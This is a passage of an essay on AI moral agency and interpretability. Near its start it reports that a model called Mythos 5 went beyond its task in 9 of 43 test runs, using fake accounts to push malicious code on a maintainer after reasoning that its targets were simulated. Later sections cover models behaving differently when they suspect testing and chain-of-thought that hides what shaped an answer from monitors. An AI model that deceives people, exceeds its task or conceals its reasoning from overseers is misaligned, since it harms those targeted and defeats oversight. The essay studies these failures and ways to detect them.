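Mythos 5's answers suggest that it could recognise the harm. Wolf distinguishes recognising the right act from carrying it out, and Mythos 5 seems to have failed at carrying it out. In the terms of Benson's dissertation, its critical judgments did not control its conduct.

But an agent can know something when asked and overlook it when busy. A woman driving to the airport may cut across a cycle lane without thinking of cyclists, though she would have said it was dangerous if a passenger had asked. The question would have drawn her attention to the danger. Asking Mythos 5 whether an attack would harm a real person may likewise draw its attention to something it would otherwise overlook. If so, its problem resembles the one that Kilov and colleagues found in some older models, which could reason about a relevant feature once they had it but were not always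 good at finding it.

One way to tell these failures apart is to ask the model whether the attack would hurt someone and then let it continue its task. If it stops attacking, it had probably just failed to notice the harm. If it says yes and attacks anyway, its judgment is not guiding its actions.

Even if Mythos 5 did recognise the harm, it is unclear whether it was able to act on that, as Rose was able to grade her papers, or was more like Wolf's addict. It stayed within the task in 34 of the 43 runs, but that doesn't settle whether it could have done so in the other 9. A kleptomaniac doesn't steal on every visit to a shop, and some of the 34 runs may not have given the model much reason or opportunity to attack anyone.

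To use fake accounts to persuade a maintainer, a model needs some idea of what makes people trust a contribution, including that they take it more seriously when several apparently independent people support it. Mythos 5 used what it had learned about honest cooperation to deceive someone. That may be enough understanding for Russell but not for Wolf, because a swindler can be good at predicting whom people will trust without caring whether that trust is deserved.

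Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. Wolf's view supports this recommendation because it requires an ability to act in accordance with the True as well as the Good, and Mythos 5 reasoned badly about whether its targets were real. A hunter who fires into a rustling bush because he has persuaded himself that nobody else comes to these woods is not much better than one who doesn't care whether anyone is there. If a model readily concludes that people aren't real whenever real people would be in its way, the fact that it is right in a simulation gives no reassurance about what it will do outside one.

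The problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies, so something peculiar to one model's training is not a good explanation for the incident.

### Why newer models attacked less

UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks.

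Awareness of being tested could make a model either less or more restrained. A model has less reason to hold back if it thinks its targets are simulated and nobody will get hurt, as Mythos 5 seems to have reasoned, but more reason if it thinks an examiner is grading its conduct. In either case it could write that the situation looks like a test, so researchers need to know what the model concludes from being in a test as well as how often it mentions one.

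If the newer models hold back only because the situation looks like a test to them, their restraint is fragile in the way that worried Rawls and could disappear in ordinary use. But they might have held back even if it hadn't looked like a test.

Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would give a little evidence about whether awareness of testing affects its behavior. If the model attacked much more often when it didn't mention a test, that awareness would probably be preventing some attacks. But equal rates would not rule this out, because a model might treat something as a test without writing that down. The runs may also differ in other ways. For instance, an obviously artificial company name might both prompt more remarks about testing and make the company a less tempting target.

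Rare misconduct is also easy to miss. If Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task in only 1% of runs, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in 43 runs would have been 0.99^43, or about 65%. A newer model that attacks someone in one of every hundred long tasks could therefore easily look entirely safe in a test of the same size.

A lower attack rate could also reflect general timidity. Some attacks are permitted in a hacking exercise, so a model that weighed the reasons for and against each attack would still attack the simulated network but leave the maintainer alone. If the maintainer had hired the institute to look for weaknesses in the project, the model would be willing to test the project within the agreed limits. A model that had only become wary of hacking would hold back from both the simulated attack and the agreed test, and one that had become wary of examiners would hold back wherever it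 expected an examiner.

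## Evidence from stated reasoning and from inside the model

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often described the people it was attacking as part of a simulation. That belief may have led to the attacks, or the written reasoning may have had little to do with them. Reading what a model writes before it acts is the easiest way to look for its reasons, but models often leave out factors that changed their answers.

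### Hints that models leave out

In a common experiment, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models problems with hints towards a particular answer, such as a pattern in the position of the answers to sample questions, or a remark that an expert favoured one option. The models' answers followed the hints, but their explanations never mentioned them.

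Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two tests of academic knowledge. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

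Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and in those cases the models' rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Newer models can therefore acknowledge hints much more often than the two that Chen and colleagues tested. But the rates depend on how the cases are classified, since three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same cases.

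Young also describes an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds generally, written reasoning is least informative about shortcuts that lead to the right answer, the kind that make an imitation hard to detect.

Suppose someone requests a patient's file with a note saying they are the clinic's largest donor. The assistant releases the file and writes that the consent form is in order. If it would have refused without the note, the form was not why it released the file. The justification is then misleading, even though it fits the choice. This differs from *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, where some models gave justifications that did not fit their choices.

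Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. They studied three small models whose reasoning did not mention a hint. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had often contributed to the answer. They also let the models try again. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped with hints hidden in the formatting.

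They are right that an omission alone doesn't prove an explanation false. A receptionist who says she refused because the patient had withdrawn consent can be telling the truth even if she doesn't mention that she was also in a hurry. But a model that mentioned a hint in only 13% of attempts would have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and someone monitoring the clinic's assistant sees only one attempt.

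Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through written reasoning that doesn't mention it. The donor's note might lead the assistant to judge the consent form more generously and therefore release the file. Its reasoning would have played a real part in the decision, but only because of the donor's money.

Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

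### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers who have a model's parameters can examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes for each token at each layer. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a fact from these numbers. If h is the list of activations, a simple probe calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where w is a list of weights, w·h is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights, and b is a single number. Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 when the fact is true and close to 0 when it is false. Researchers think of w as a direction, because moving h along it makes the probe more confident.

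*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains a probe for each of six "moral foundations", kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness, that some psychologists distinguish. The probes' six directions were related but distinct, with an average similarity of 0.26 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model but not that the model uses it. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) makes a similar point: activity that researchers have labelled as ethical may have little effect on the answer even if it is prominent, and a model could also reason morally using parts that nobody has labelled that way.

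To find out what a model uses to reach an answer, researchers remove some of its internal activity while it is running, add to it, or replace it with activity from another run. If the answer changes while the text stays the same, the change in activity must be the cause.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a 2024 experiment by Templeton and colleagues, who found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the model processed pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge or descriptions of it in many languages. They then raised its activity to ten times its usual maximum. When someone asked Claude about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

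Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding that such research might reveal. Conceptual understanding is the ability to connect different descriptions of the same thing, as when the assistant recognises "please don't show this to anyone after all" as a withdrawal of consent. State-of-the-world understanding is the ability to keep track of particular facts, such as this patient's withdrawal of consent. Principled understanding is the ability to grasp a rule behind many facts. As an example of this third kind, they cite small models that memorise examples for a long time and then, quite suddenly, begin to solve new ones, usually as their inner workings become simpler.

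Wolf's condition requires something like all three, because an assistant could notice every withdrawal of consent and still not appreciate why consent matters.

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal state as something like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Suppose researchers find a state in the assistant that seems to represent whether a patient has consented. It should usually be right and should not indicate both that she has consented and that she hasn't. The model should represent truth in the same way on other subjects, and the state should guide what the model does. A probe can help test the first three, but testing the last requires an intervention.

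### Changing a fact while the text stays the same

Researchers could get direct evidence about whether a model meets Wolf's condition by altering its representation of a morally relevant fact. If the model meets the condition, its verdict and action should change as the newly represented fact requires.

In the clinic example, researchers could start with several hundred pairs of files that differ only in whether the patient has withdrawn her consent. They would train a probe on half the pairs and test it on the rest, which should include new wordings and other languages. The probe should not flag files in which someone else's consent has lapsed.

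Next, they would give the assistant a file in which the patient's consent still stands, along with a request from her husband, whom she has allowed to see it. As the assistant processed the file, they would replace h with

h′ = h + (c − w·h)w

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and c is the average of w·h in files where the patient has withdrawn her consent. The change sets w·h to c and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The file still records her consent, but the assistant's activations now represent it as withdrawn.

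An assistant that tracks consent should refuse to release the file. The researchers should check whether it withholds the file, because it might write that releasing the file would be wrong and then send it anyway. They should also try the opposite change, which should make the assistant release a file whose owner has withdrawn her consent.

The change should make no difference where consent doesn't decide the matter. The assistant should still tell a doctor about an unconscious patient's penicillin allergy and give a caller the clinic's opening hours. If it refused those requests too, the researchers would probably have found a general tendency to refuse. If the intervention changed nothing, the result would be harder to interpret than a positive one, because the assistant might be relying on the words of the form, or later layers might have restored the original value from the file.

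The same method could help in cases that conduct alone can't settle, such as the son who gives generously to please his wise mother. Researchers could look for a state inside the model that represents whether raters would approve of releasing a file, and change it while leaving the representation of consent alone. If the assistant's decision changed with the expected approval, it would be acting like the son, even if its ordinary conduct had been consistent.

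### What researchers have changed so far

In *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) looked for individual neurons (small units within a model's layers) that respond to morality. They wrote pairs of statements with opposite moral views, for example that people should always help a stranger in distress and that ignoring one is acceptable. They called a neuron moral if it was noticeably more active for the moral statement in at least 55% to 60% of pairs. When they switched off neurons linked to care, some models gave less empathetic answers.

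A threshold of 55% is low. With 50 pairs, for example, a neuron that favoured either statement at random would reach it about a quarter of the time, although requiring a noticeable difference would exclude some of these neurons. Schacht and Lanquillon also measured the effect with a probe that distinguished moral text from neutral text. A model could score lower on this probe by using fewer words about kindness, even if its decisions stayed the same. Switching off neurons also sometimes affected grammar.

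*Value Entanglement* (2026) checks for such side effects by reversing a "morality" direction inside a model and then testing the model's ratings of grammar and economic value as well as its moral ratings.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found directions in the activations of 14 models for five moral foundations, which were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They calculated each direction by subtracting the average activations for one set of scenarios from those for another. Adding a direction to a model's activations steadily shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. The directions were already present after pretraining, which supports the idea that later training can build on moral distinctions a model has already learned.

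But adding the care direction makes a model give care more weight in general, which does not test whether it detects that a particular person is suffering. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci likewise edit a model's internal pathways to bring its reasoning closer to a chosen ethical framework. Both methods change the model's standards, but a test of tracking has to change a fact and check whether the model applies its existing standards to the new fact.

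Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) come closer to the proposed experiment in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They used pairs of phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". They ran each of 14 small and medium-sized models on the worse phrase, but copied in the output of one attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier words, from the model's run on the better phrase. The text still contained "mocking", so any rise in approving words such as "acceptable" had to come from the copied output.

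For each model, they selected the ten heads that had seemed most important for moral answers in an earlier set of pairs, and tested them on 227 new pairs that people had checked. With the word "morally" in the prompt, disabling these heads removed a median of 23% of the models' preference for the better phrase in moral pairs. It removed 28% in pairs about prudence, manners, taste or evidence. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics test, it removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while disabling ten randomly chosen heads removed 1% to 3%.

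So the models seem to use much the same internal processes to judge a theft and a rude remark. This doesn't count against Wolf's condition, which doesn't require a separate faculty for morality.

The result matters more for Benson's account, which requires agents to know which standards apply and to use that knowledge. When Liga and colleagues asked what each phrase was "a matter of", the models chose the same one of five standards as the human raters for 81% to 92% of prompts. A probe could also identify the standard 83% of the time from the output of the ten selected heads, and it did just as well with ten random heads, so the information was easy to find. But the models made little use of it. Disabling the direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested this way.

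They may not have needed it, because each pair involved mainly one standard. A better test would make standards conflict. For example, shouting at a stranger is rude, but staying silent is much worse if a car is about to hit him.

Liga and colleagues also found that another set of components responded mostly to the word "morally", although they had seemed to detect moral content because they distinguished moral from neutral prompts. These components were almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for phrases about right and wrong.

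Unlike the proposed experiment, this one doesn't isolate a fact like the child's distress, because copying a head's output can transfer anything that distinguishes comforting from mocking, including the pleasantness of the word. It also mostly measures verdicts. When the models instead had to choose between two options, for moral pairs, disabling the ten heads had more effect than disabling any of the random sets of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. The parts that produce a model's verdict may not always be the ones that guide its choice.

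### The limits of looking inside

Newer tools translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another model's activations in words and a third to reconstruct the activations from the description. They found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The same method might help explain why newer Claude models attacked less often in the UK institute's replays. But training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, and partly false ones might do so too, so they checked their findings with other methods.

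Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore turned to work likely to help with safety sooner, including tools like this one, though it does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

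The experiment with the clinic's files needs only one representation and a way to change it, not a complete account. But without a complete account, researchers could miss other influences. For example, they might show that consent affects the assistant's decisions but never discover that a large donation can override it.

Even a complete account would not by itself show whether a model represents what is wrong or only what people call wrong. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a theory on which an internal state's function is to represent whatever training selected it to represent. Suppose the clinic's raters, who let spouses see everything, trained a state in the assistant that marks a release as wrong. Training would have selected a state that ignores releases to spouses, so on this theory its failure to mark a release to a husband who had no consent would not count as an error.

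*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports that the relations between its six moral directions reflect the statistics of the training text. One would expect this if a model had learned which things people condemn together. But children also learn the word "wrong" from how other people use it, and some later conclude that those people were mistaken.

Researchers can test whether a state inside a model represents wrongness or the opinions of the people in a story by changing those opinions. Suppose a man reads his wife's private letters, and the villagers approve in one version and disapprove in another. A state that represents the villagers' opinion should change between the versions, while one that represents wrongness should stay much the same if the wife is equally distressed in both. But a state that represents the usual opinion in the training text would also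 stay the same, so this test can't distinguish it from one that represents wrongness.

To separate wrongness from the prevailing opinion in a model's training text, researchers need a case where most of the text is mistaken. They could train a model on writings that nearly all defend slavery but also describe what enslaved people suffered. They could then look for an internal state that responds to theft, assault and other acts condemned in the text, and check whether it also responds to slavery. If it did, and altering it changed the model's verdict on slavery, the model would probably be doing more than repeating the views in its training text. Researchers could run this test only for moral mistakes they had already recognised.
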